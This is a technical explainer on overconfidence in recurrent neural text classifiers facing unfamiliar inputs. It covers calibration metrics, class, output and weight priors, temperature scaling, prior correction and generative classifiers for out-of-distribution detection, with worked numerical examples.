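# Calibrated priors and overconfidence in recurrent neural classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

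## Recurrent classifiers, confidence and the three kinds of prior

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time, such as a sentence word by word, and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. Engineers use RNNs to classify text, speech and sensor signals. After reading the whole sequence, the network outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. Suppose someone trains one on film reviews to tell positive from negative, then feeds it a photo caption: "A man in a red jacket waits at a crossing." The caption expresses no opinion, but the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 98%.

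The 98% is an illustration, but measured values come close. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network to tag words in the Wall Street Journal with their parts of speech. On weblog text, its confidence, meaning the largest class probability it outputs for an input, averaged 93%. The two broad remedies are to recalibrate the output probabilities after training and to change a prior, meaning a probability that the modeller fixes before seeing the evidence. No established method for recurrent networks is called "calibrated priors", and "prior" can refer to three different objects, so whether changing a prior can help depends heavily on which one is meant.

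### From a sequence to a probability

At each step t the network combines its hidden state, the vector that summarises everything so far, with the next input:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here x_t is the vector for the t-th word, and the function f has the same weights at every step. In the simplest version, which *Depth-Gated LSTM* (2015) writes out, f multiplies the old state and the new input each by its own weight matrix and adds the results. It then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, usually tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

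Simple networks of this kind are hard to train on long sequences, and the usual choice is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It adds a second vector, the memory cell c_t, and three gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state. Without some refinements that Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, describe, the update is

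c_t = F_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + I_t ⊙ z_t

h_t = O_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and z_t is new content computed from the current word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate F_t sets how much of the old memory survives, the input gate I_t how much new content enters, and the output gate O_t how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. With a forget gate close to 1, the word "dreadful" in the opening line of a review can still count a hundred words later. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simplified relative that merges the input and forget gates into one and does without the separate memory cell.

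After the last word the classifier multiplies the final hidden state by one more weight matrix and adds a constant for each class. The results are the logits, one score s_k per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class 73%, a gap of 3 gives it 95%, and a gap of 3.9 gives it the 98% in the photograph caption. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that because the exponential grows so fast, small additions to the logits can change the output a great deal, and an even spread over the classes is a rare response to an unfamiliar input. The formula also has no "none of these" option. The probabilities of the k classes must sum to 1, so the classifier can never report a confidence below 1/k, or 50% with two classes.

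### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, the probability of a correct answer given confidence p should equal p, for every p between 0 and 1. A classifier is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy. Both are properties of a collection of predictions, so calibration can't be checked on a single answer.

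The common summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins B_m by their confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with the bin sizes as weights:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Take 1,000 held-out film reviews and three bins, with made-up numbers:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
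|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 216 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 455 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.030 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points. This classifier is overconfident in every bin, but the ECE alone doesn't show that because it uses the absolute value of each gap. The ECE also depends somewhat on where the bin edges fall. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, whereas Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, put about 100 predictions in each bin because confidences cluster.

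A low ECE guarantees neither useful predictions nor calibration on unfamiliar inputs. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a classifier that always answers "negative" with confidence 0.5 has an ECE of zero, though it cannot tell the two apart. ECE also describes only the data on which it was computed, so an ECE of zero on film reviews does not guarantee calibration on photograph captions. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test sets all come from the same distribution. Their preferred fix, temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one number fitted on held-out data), relies on the same assumption.

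### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. That definition lumps together cases that call for opposite behaviour.

The caption belongs to neither class, so no answer the classifier can give is right. Survey authors call this semantic shift, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should make no prediction when the labels themselves differ. If the input is instead a restaurant review, such as "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude," then "negative" is the correct answer and 98% may be a reasonable confidence, even though the classifier was never trained on reviews of soup or waiters. Computer vision researchers usually call this covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a vision system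 that encounters a bicycle for the first time, and covariate shift with one that encounters familiar objects at night.

For text, Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, make the difference precise. They split whatever represents a text into semantic features, which vary with the class ("rude", "beautifully"), and background features, which do not ("film", "restaurant"). Bayes' rule gives

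p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y) = p p(semantic | y) p(y)

Since the background has the same distribution in every class, its factor is a constant and cancels, which leaves

p(y | x) ∝ p(semantic | y) p(y)

An ideal classifier therefore gives the same probabilities whether the rude person is a waiter or an usher. Its confidence cannot reveal that the text came from a new source, and there is no reason why it should. Real networks are not ideal in this sense, because training can attach weight to background words that merely happened to go with one class. Still, the derivation is a fair guide to what a strong classifier does. One that Arora and colleagues trained on film reviews was right on 95.4% of reviews of businesses, almost exactly its score on films. (It was a transformer, an architecture that processes all the words together instead of carrying a state from one to the next.)

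The weblog tagger's labels still apply to weblogs, so its average confidence of 93% is excessive only if fewer than 93% of its tags were correct. High confidence on an OOD input is a reason to check accuracy, and it is overconfidence if accuracy is lower than confidence. Accuracy is always zero on inputs from an unseen class, because the classifier cannot predict a class it was not trained on.

### Measuring detection

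Even badly calibrated confidence might separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, provided that it is lower for the unfamiliar ones. A simple detector flags every input whose confidence falls below a threshold. Because the choice of threshold is arbitrary, researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one.

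Suppose four film reviews have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70, and two captions have 0.98 and 0.60. That makes eight pairs of one caption and one review. The caption at 0.60 has lower confidence than all four reviews, and the caption at 0.98 has lower confidence than only one, so the AUROC is 5/8, or 0.625. For a GRU trained on film reviews, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 0.54 against restaurant reviews and 0.585 against image captions, both close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. Both count as failures of detection, but the restaurant result is less serious, because some of the confidence on restaurant reviews was presumably justified, while none of it was on captions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) found scores below 0.5 for some detectors on transformer classifiers, and suggests that this happened because the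 restaurant reviews were longer and contained more clues to sentiment than the film reviews used in training.

AUROC ignores how common OOD inputs are, which matters a lot in practice. If a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones, then among 10,000 inputs of which 100 are OOD, it raises 95 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in eleven is correct. If half of the inputs were OOD, about nine alarms in ten would be correct. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how common OOD inputs are. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of OOD inputs caught. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of OOD inputs in the test set, so an AUPR means little without that share. In the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, there is one OOD input for every five familiar ones, so guessing scores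 about 0.17.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall is measured at a single strict threshold, and papers define it in two ways. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their figure is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs (90% for text). Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat familiar inputs as positive, so theirs is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the second convention. The two numbers are not comparable, even for the same detector on the same data. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes leaves it unchanged.

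A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on familiar inputs yet bad at detecting unfamiliar ones, or badly calibrated yet good at detection. For example, a classifier that gives half of all film reviews a confidence of 0.98 and is right on 98% of them, and gives the other half 0.70 and is right on 70%, has an ECE of zero. If it also gives every photograph caption 0.98, each caption ties with the first half of the reviews, which counts as half a win, and has higher confidence than the second half, which counts as a loss. The AUROC is then 0.25, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, while the ECE on film reviews is still zero. Conversely, a classifier that gives every film review 0.99 but gets only 80% of them right, and gives every caption 0.95, is badly overconfident on reviews but separates them from captions perfectly.

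Calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs can also diverge in measured results, though less dramatically. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration with Finite-State Probabilistic RNNs*, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2020) report that an LSTM with a prior on its weights was better calibrated on film reviews than a plain LSTM, but its confidence was less useful for telling customer reviews from film reviews. When a method is said to "improve uncertainty", it is therefore worth checking whether it improved calibration or detection.

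### Three priors

**The class prior** is the probability of each class before seeing the input, p(y) in Bayes' rule above. A classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews learns a 50/50 prior. If 80% of the reviews it classifies in use are negative, its probabilities will be miscalibrated, and calibrating the class prior means replacing the training proportions with the real ones. This correction assumes what *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls label shift, in which p(y) changes but p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. A photograph caption violates this assumption because it belongs to neither class.

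**The output prior** is a distribution over whole vectors of class probabilities, to which predictions should return when the input contains no evidence about the class. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, with one positive parameter α_k per class. Its average vector has entries α_k / Σα, and the sum Σα sets how tightly the distribution clusters around that average. With two classes, parameters of 1 and 1 make every split between positive and negative equally likely, while 50 and 50 put nearly all the weight close to an even split. Calibrating an output prior means choosing the fallback vector and how strongly the prior pulls predictions toward it, then training the network so that its predictions on unfamiliar inputs return to that prior.

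A class prior and an output prior are easy to confuse because they can contain the same numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues train their classifiers towards equal probabilities on unfamiliar text, but note that with unbalanced classes one could aim for the class proportions instead. The class prior would then be the target of the output prior. Even with the same numbers, their effects differ: a 50/50 class prior leaves the caption at 98% because the logits still differ by 3.9, whereas a 50/50 output prior removes that difference if training has made it effective.

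**The weight prior** belongs to Bayesian networks and concerns the network's parameters. Before training, the modeller assigns each weight a distribution, often a normal distribution around zero with some chosen spread. The training data D narrow this down to a posterior distribution over weights, and the prediction averages over it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In practice a program draws a few weight settings, runs the RNN once with each and averages the class probabilities. Calibrating this prior would mean choosing the spread, or the whole shape of the distribution, so that the averaged predictions have the right confidence. A spread of 0.1 or 1 on a recurrent weight does not obviously translate into a probability for "negative", because the weight acts again at every word and its effect then passes through gates and a softmax. Wang and colleagues name two major and often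 debated difficulties with Bayesian networks. One is choosing the right prior, and the other is computing the posterior, which can only be approximated.

The averaging can help separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single network's output does not distinguish. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible. For example, a review that praises the acting but criticizes the plot may split human readers evenly, and more training data would not settle it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data could reduce it. The standard way to separate them uses entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference.

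If two plausible networks both give the mixed review 50/50, their average is 50/50 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, none of it epistemic. If one network gives the photograph caption 98% negative and the other gives it 98% positive, the average and total are the same, but each network alone has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so 0.86 bits are epistemic. Wang and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which two models both predict 0.3 and 0.7 for two classes. The total is 0.88 bits in each model, but the epistemic part is zero in one and 0.15 bits in the other. They note that the two models are equally well calibrated because their predicted probabilities are identical. The epistemic part depends entirely on disagreement between networks, so it is also zero if every network that is plausible under the posterior gives the caption 98% negative.

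## Theory: what changing class priors or temperature can do

The class prior is the easiest of the three priors to change, because the correction applies to the output probabilities and the network needs no retraining. Temperature scaling also adjusts these probabilities without retraining. Both methods use no information about the input beyond the class probabilities, which limits what they can do about a photograph caption.

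### Replacing the class prior

Suppose that 90% of the training reviews were positive and 10% negative, but that the reviews in use are half and half. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule, which holds in both settings. With a prime marking the new setting,

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

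p′(x | y) = p′(y | x) p′(x) / p′(y)

They assume that each class still produces the same inputs with the same probabilities, so p′(x | y) = p(x | y), and only the class proportions differ. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

p′(y | x) = [p(x) / p′(x)] × [p′(y) / p(y)] × p(y | x)

The first factor is the same for every class, so it follows from the requirement that the new probabilities sum to 1. What remains is

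p′(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × p′(y) / p(y)

To change the class priors, one multiplies each class probability by the ratio of its new prior p′(y) to its old prior p(y), then rescales the results to sum to one. Adding log(p′(y)/p(y)) to each logit has the same effect.

For the film reviews, the ratio is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for "positive" and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for "negative". If the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.999, the products are 0.555 and 0.005, and the corrected probability is 0.991. If it gives "positive" 0.60, the products are 0.333 and 2, so the corrected probability is 0.14 and the answer changes to "negative". The correction lowers the logit of "positive" by log 9, or about 2.2, in both reviews, but the logit starts at 6.9 in the first and only 0.4 in the second. The correction therefore changes the probabilities of doubtful predictions a lot and those of extreme ones hardly at all.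 It can also raise confidence, as in the second review, which ends up "negative" with a confidence of 0.86, or in a caption that the network classifies as negative with 98% confidence, which rises to 99.8%.

Correcting the class priors helps when the inputs are familiar but the classes appear in new proportions. Saerens and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network (one with no hidden state carried forward) on an artificial problem with two equally common classes, then tested it with the classes at 10% and 90%. Correcting with the true proportions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. If the new proportions are unknown, their method estimates them from the unlabelled inputs. It starts from the training proportions, corrects every prediction, takes the average of the corrected predictions as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. On diabetes records where one class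 had fallen from 50% to 20%, this raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, while correcting with the true proportions raised it to 78.3%. On the artificial problem, the correction lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points when the proportions had not changed.

A caption belongs to neither class, so it breaks the assumption and can also distort the estimate of the class proportions. For example, a classifier trained on balanced classes might separate 1,000 film reviews perfectly, half of them negative, but also label 250 captions negative with 98% confidence. The repeated averaging then settles at about 60% negative, although only 50% of the reviews are negative. The correction uses this estimate and raises the confidence on the captions from 98% to 98.6%.

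It is less clear whether the correction works for restaurant reviews. It remains valid in the ideal case of Arora and colleagues, where the new source changes p(x | y) by the same factor in every class, but it fails if reviewers in the new source express a class differently. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns of such failures when the distributions within classes also change, and proposes splitting each class into subclasses whose proportions can shift separately.

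### Temperature and the order of confidences

With two classes and a logit gap of size g, dividing the logits by T gives the confidence

1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, and more strongly the higher the temperature. At T = 2, a confidence of 0.999 becomes 0.969. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does too. The table compares this with the prior correction:

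| Network's probability of "positive" | After changing the prior from 0.9/0.1 to 0.5/0.5 | After temperature scaling with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.969 |
| 0.98 | 0.845 | 0.875 |
| 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.60 | 0.143 | 0.551 |
| 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.250 |

The formula always increases with g, whatever the value of T. If a caption has higher confidence than a review before scaling, it still does afterwards. AUROC depends only on that order, so with two classes no temperature can change an AUROC based on confidence. In the earlier example of four film reviews and two captions, T = 2 moves the reviews to 0.91, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60 and the captions to 0.875 and 0.55, and the AUROC is still 5/8. (Rounding can cause small exceptions. In ordinary single-precision arithmetic, any gap above about 17 gives a confidence of exactly 1, and a higher temperature can separate such ties.)

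Raising the temperature T to about 19 would lower the classifier's confidence on the caption from 98% to 55%, but it would also lower its confidence on a review from 99.9% to 59%, making it badly underconfident on the inputs it was trained for.

With three or more classes the order can change, because confidence then depends on the gaps to all the other classes. Suppose input A has logits 10, 7 and 0, and input B has logits 4, 0 and 0:

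| | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.953 | 0.813 |
| Input B | 0.965 | 0.787 |

At T = 1 the closest rival matters most, and A's is only 3 behind. Raising the temperature gives more weight to distant rivals, of which B has two. For very large T the confidence with K classes is approximately

(1/K) × [1 + (s_max − s̄)/T]

where s_max is the largest logit and s̄ the average of all K. The ranking then depends only on how far the leading logit lies above the average. If A is a familiar input and B an unfamiliar one, the higher temperature helps detection, and if it's the other way round, it hurts. Nothing in the mathematics favours either case, so the question is empirical.

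A temperature chosen for detection need not affect the reported probabilities. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the original network classifies an image as before once the detector has accepted it as familiar.

Changing the class prior can alter the order of inputs by confidence even with two classes, because it adds a different constant to each logit. Suppose the classifier trained on 90% positive reviews calls a caption positive with confidence 0.95 and a genuine review negative with confidence 0.80. Correcting to equal priors changes these confidences to 0.68 for the caption and 0.97 for the review, so the review now has the higher confidence, as a detector needs. But if the caption is called negative with 0.80 and the review positive with 0.95, the same correction turns a right order into a wrong one. Whether a new class prior improves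 detection therefore depends on which class the classifier tends to assign to unfamiliar inputs.

### What the class probabilities leave out

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, write the probability of an input together with its label as a product:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p(x)

In their example, a classifier has learned to tell cows from camels. A blurred photograph of a cow makes p(y | x) uncertain, whereas a photograph of a screwdriver has a low p(x) because almost no training image looked like it. An ordinary classifier learns only p(y | x). Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz point out that, even after temperature scaling, such a classifier cannot determine that an input belongs to none of its classes.

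The second factor can vanish completely, as a numerical example shows. Suppose the two sentiments are equally common, and a film review has a log-probability of −50 under "negative" and −54 under "positive", while a caption of the same length has −80 and −84. The difference is 4 in both cases, so Bayes' rule gives "negative" a probability of 98.2% both times, although the caption is about ten trillion times less probable as an input. No function of the class probabilities can distinguish the two inputs, and that includes temperature scaling and the prior correction. Dividing p(y | x) by p(y), as some speech recognisers do, doesn't help either, because the result is p(x | y)/p(x) and p(x) is still unknown.

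Adding a class called "none of these" with a prior of, say, 10% may look like a way out. With π for that prior, Bayes' rule gives

p(none | x) = π p(x | none) / [π p(x | none) + (1 − π) p(x | known)]

This requires a density for unfamiliar inputs and another for familiar ones, and an ordinary classifier provides neither. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe the usual practice as computing a separate score for how unusual an input is and rejecting every input that scores above a threshold. A common threshold is the 95th percentile of the score on familiar validation data, which rejects about 5% of familiar inputs, including some that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

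The logits themselves might contain more than the probabilities, because the softmax discards their overall level. Training, however, does not tie that level to p(x): adding the same number to every logit of an input leaves the training loss unchanged. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, restore the link for image classifiers by adding conditions. They scale the network's internal feature vector z to length 1, assume that the features of each class cluster around a mean direction μ_j in a particular mathematical form, and assume equal class priors. Then

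T × log Σ_j exp(μ_j · z / T)

equals T × log p(z) plus a constant, and a low value marks an unusual input. The density is that of z rather than of x, so the score misses whatever the network discards on the way from one to the other. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz warn that classifiers tend to discard information irrelevant to their classes, and that this information may be what would reveal an unfamiliar input.

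### When the training classes are imbalanced

Class priors matter for detecting unfamiliar inputs when some classes are much more common than others in training. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, found the same two patterns in the errors of several image detectors. The detectors often flagged familiar images from rare classes as unfamiliar, and the unfamiliar images they missed mostly received the labels of common classes.

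To explain this, Liu and colleagues write i for "x belongs to one of the known classes". A detector estimates P(i | x), a classifier estimates P(y | x, i), and the product of the two is P(y | x). They relate this to what a model would estimate if all K classes were equally common:

P_bal(y | x) = γ_y(x) × P(y | x) / P(y), with γ_y(x) = (1/K) × P_bal(x | y) / P(x | y)

Summing over the classes turns the left side into P_bal(i | x), and P(i | x) comes out of the sum on the right:

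P_bal(i | x) = β(x) × P(i | x), with β(x) = Σ_y γ_y(x) × P(y | x, i) / P(y)

The factor β(x) is the class-dependent bias. If the distributions within the classes do not change, γ is 1/K. With balanced training classes, β is then 1 for every input, so no correction is needed. With training priors of 0.9 and 0.1, β is 0.56 for an input that the classifier assigns to the common class with probability 0.999, and 5.0 for one that it assigns to the rare class with the same probability. Multiplying by β makes the detector more likely to flag inputs assigned to the common class and less likely to flag those assigned to the rare one, which counteracts both error patterns.

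With γ = 1/K, β is the same sum that normalises the correction of Saerens and colleagues, and it equals p′(x)/p(x), the factor that cancelled out of the class probabilities. Changing the class proportions changes how probable a familiar input is overall. This does not affect the choice between classes, but it matters when the input may belong to none of them. Liu and colleagues nevertheless treat p(x) as the same in both settings in their proof, which cannot be exactly right if only the proportions change. As a result, an input with P(i | x) = 0.5 and β = 5 gets a "probability" of 2.5, the product of the two. Liu and colleagues add a penalty during training to keep this product below 1. If the unfamiliar inputs and their share stay the same, β should instead multiply the odds, which would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.83.

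Their experiments used a ten-class photograph collection in which the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest. The baseline was a convolutional network with an additional output, trained on a separate set of outlier images to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The false-positive rate here is the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones.

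| Use of the bias term | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | 33.4% |
| After training, γ constant | 0.903 | 32.1% |
| After training, γ estimated for each class | 0.909 | 30.8% |
| During training, γ learned for each class and input | 0.922 | 30.0% |

The second row is the closest to a pure change of class prior, and it gains almost nothing. Most of the improvement requires a learned γ, which can also account for other differences between common and rare classes, such as how well a few images represent a class. Using a constant γ during training lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.898. With the best version, accuracy on familiar images rose from 78.2% to 79.6%. On a larger collection, adding the learned term to an existing method for imbalanced image data raised the AUROC from 0.680 to 0.747.

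The imbalance had a larger effect than the simple correction. Liu and colleagues report that a detector trained with the outlier-exposure method of Hendrycks and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.898 at an imbalance ratio of 100 to 1 and 0.931 at 50 to 1, although the more balanced set presumably also contained more images of the rare classes.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, trace the problem to the assumption, made by several detection methods, that an unfamiliar input is equally likely to fall into any known class. They argue that in several common situations the probabilities should instead follow the class proportions in training. On this view, an input with no evidence about its class should produce a prediction that matches those proportions. They report that two ways of building the class prior into existing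 detectors improve detection when the training data are imbalanced.

A test on a recurrent network supports them. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, trained an LSTM that reads in both directions to sort requests to a digital assistant into 12 types, such as setting an alarm. They tested it on about 4,600 sentences that annotators had written to fall outside all 12, such as "how much did I spend yesterday". One of their scores is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities lie from a reference distribution r:

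Σ_y p(y | x) × log[p(y | x) / r(y)]

A low value marks the sentence as suspicious. The AUROC was 0.769 with equal probabilities as the reference and 0.958 with the class proportions of the training set.

The two-class case helps explain why the reference matters. With equal probabilities as r, full confidence in either class scores 0.69. With proportions of 0.9 and 0.1, full confidence in the common class scores only 0.11, while full confidence in the rare class scores 2.3. A confident vote for the common class then becomes weak evidence that the input is familiar. The result is large for a change that needs no retraining, but it depends on class imbalance. On a second set of requests with nearly equal classes, the two references gave almost the same scores. The class proportions are used here only to score a trained network, and training a network to fall back on them is a separate remedy.

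### Recurrent classifiers that model the input

All these corrections try to get around a missing p(x). A generative classifier supplies it by learning p(x | y) and p(y) instead of p(y | x). Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, built one from an LSTM that predicts the next word. At each step the network joins its hidden state to a learned vector for the class and outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole text under class y is the product

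p(x | y) = p(x_1 | y) × p(x_2 | x_1, y) × … × p(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1), y)

To classify a text, the program runs this calculation once for each class, multiplies each result by the class prior, and picks the largest. The sum of the same products is the missing quantity:

p(x) = Σ_y p(x | y) p(y)

In the earlier numerical example, log p(x) is about −50.7 for the review and −80.7 for the caption, so a threshold between these values separates them even though both have a 98.2% probability of being "negative". The class prior is now an explicit input that users can replace. Adding a class also takes less work, because one version keeps a separate LSTM for each class and only needs another LSTM and updated class proportions.

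Yogatama and colleagues trained on news articles from three of four topics and tested whether low p(x) could identify articles from the fourth. Articles on the held-out topic tended to have lower p(x) than the others. They plotted this for two of the topics but reported no AUROC, so it is unclear how well p(x) separates the two groups.

Gangal and colleagues measured this with a generative classifier of similar design. They also tried dividing p(x) by the probability that a second LSTM, the background model, gives the same sentence. They trained the background model on sentences with about half the words replaced by random ones. It still learns which words are common but little about how requests are put together, so the ratio should cancel the contribution of common words. The table gives AUROCs for the sentences written as outsiders and for a second dataset, SNIPS, in which the unfamiliar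 sentences come from request types left out of training.

| Score | Sentences written as outsiders | SNIPS, held-out types |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.708 | 0.935 |
| Confidence at T = 1,000 | 0.769 | 0.943 |
| Distance from class proportions | 0.958 | 0.945 |
| p(x) from a language model without classes | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| p(x) from the generative classifier | 0.974 | 0.852 |
| Generative p(x) divided by background model, replacements drawn by word frequency | 0.979 | 0.958 |
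| The same, replacements drawn by the square root of frequency | 0.982 | 0.942 |

On the outsider sentences, p(x) greatly outperforms confidence but only slightly outperforms the distance from the class proportions. On SNIPS, p(x) alone is worse than confidence and needs the background model to match it. The differences between the best scores on SNIPS are small compared with the variation between runs, which used different choices of held-out types, and the test set has only 700 sentences. p(x) may do poorly there because held-out requests, such as one to play a song, use much the same everyday words as the familiar requests, but Gangal and colleagues did not test that explanation.

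A raw p(x) has other known weaknesses. *OOD Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* describes density-based detection as unreliable for images and ratios of densities as more successful. Gangal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave unfamiliar data higher probabilities than familiar test data. In text, length lowers p(x), because each additional word multiplies it by another factor below 1. A 20-word review with an average log-probability of −5 per word totals −100, so it looks less familiar than a 10-word caption that averages −8 per word and totals −80. The requests in both datasets average about seven words, so these results provide little evidence about detection among texts of very different lengths.

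The gain in detection also comes at a cost on familiar inputs. Yogatama and colleagues compared their generative LSTMs with an ordinary LSTM classifier on six datasets, and the ordinary one was more accurate on all of them:

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Generative, one LSTM per class | Generative, shared LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 92.1% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| Sogou (news topics) | 94.9% | 93.5% | 90.3% |
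| Yelp, positive or negative | 92.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| Yelp, one to five stars | 59.6% | 51.9% | 52.7% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 98.7% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Yahoo (question topics) | 73.7% | 70.5% | 69.3% |

With only 5 to 1,000 training examples per class, the generative version with a shared LSTM did better in almost all cases, except on AG News. The generative version takes longer to train because the network must compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every step. Training took about two hours instead of 20 minutes on the smallest dataset, and two days instead of six hours on the largest. An operator could avoid the loss of accuracy by using the ordinary classifier for the labels and a generative model only as the detector, but would have to run both.

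A generative classifier does not make the class probabilities themselves less extreme. Bayes' rule still divides by p(x), and the differences between the classes add up over the text. If each word of a caption favours "negative" by an average of 0.1 on the log scale, the total difference is 4 after 40 words, which gives "negative" a probability of 98%, and 10 after 100 words, which gives 99.995%.

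## Theory: why recurrent networks stay confident and what a weight prior changes

A new class prior or a temperature adjusts the output of one trained network, whereas a weight prior leads to an average over many networks. Whether that average is less confident about a photograph caption depends on what made the single network confident. The best-known explanation of high confidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from work on feed-forward networks, and only part of it applies to recurrent ones.

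### Confidence far from the training data

Many feed-forward networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiply an input x by a growing number α. From some point on, αx stays in a single region, where the gap between the logits of two classes is

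s_1 − s_2 = α (v_1 − v_2) · x + (a_1 − a_2)

Here v_k and a_k are the weights and the constant for class k in that region. Unless two classes have identical weights there, the gaps grow without limit for almost every x, and the confidence approaches 1. For example, if the gap is 0.2α + 1, the confidence is 77% at α = 1, 95% at α = 10 and 99.998% at α = 50. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, but the confidence still reaches 99.997% at α = 100. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method that works only on the classifier's outputs can detect such inputs.

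Radial basis function networks, by contrast, give the classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training data. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training input x_l, so the logits are all close to zero when x is far from every training input. Hein and colleagues also prove this, and call obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks an important open problem.

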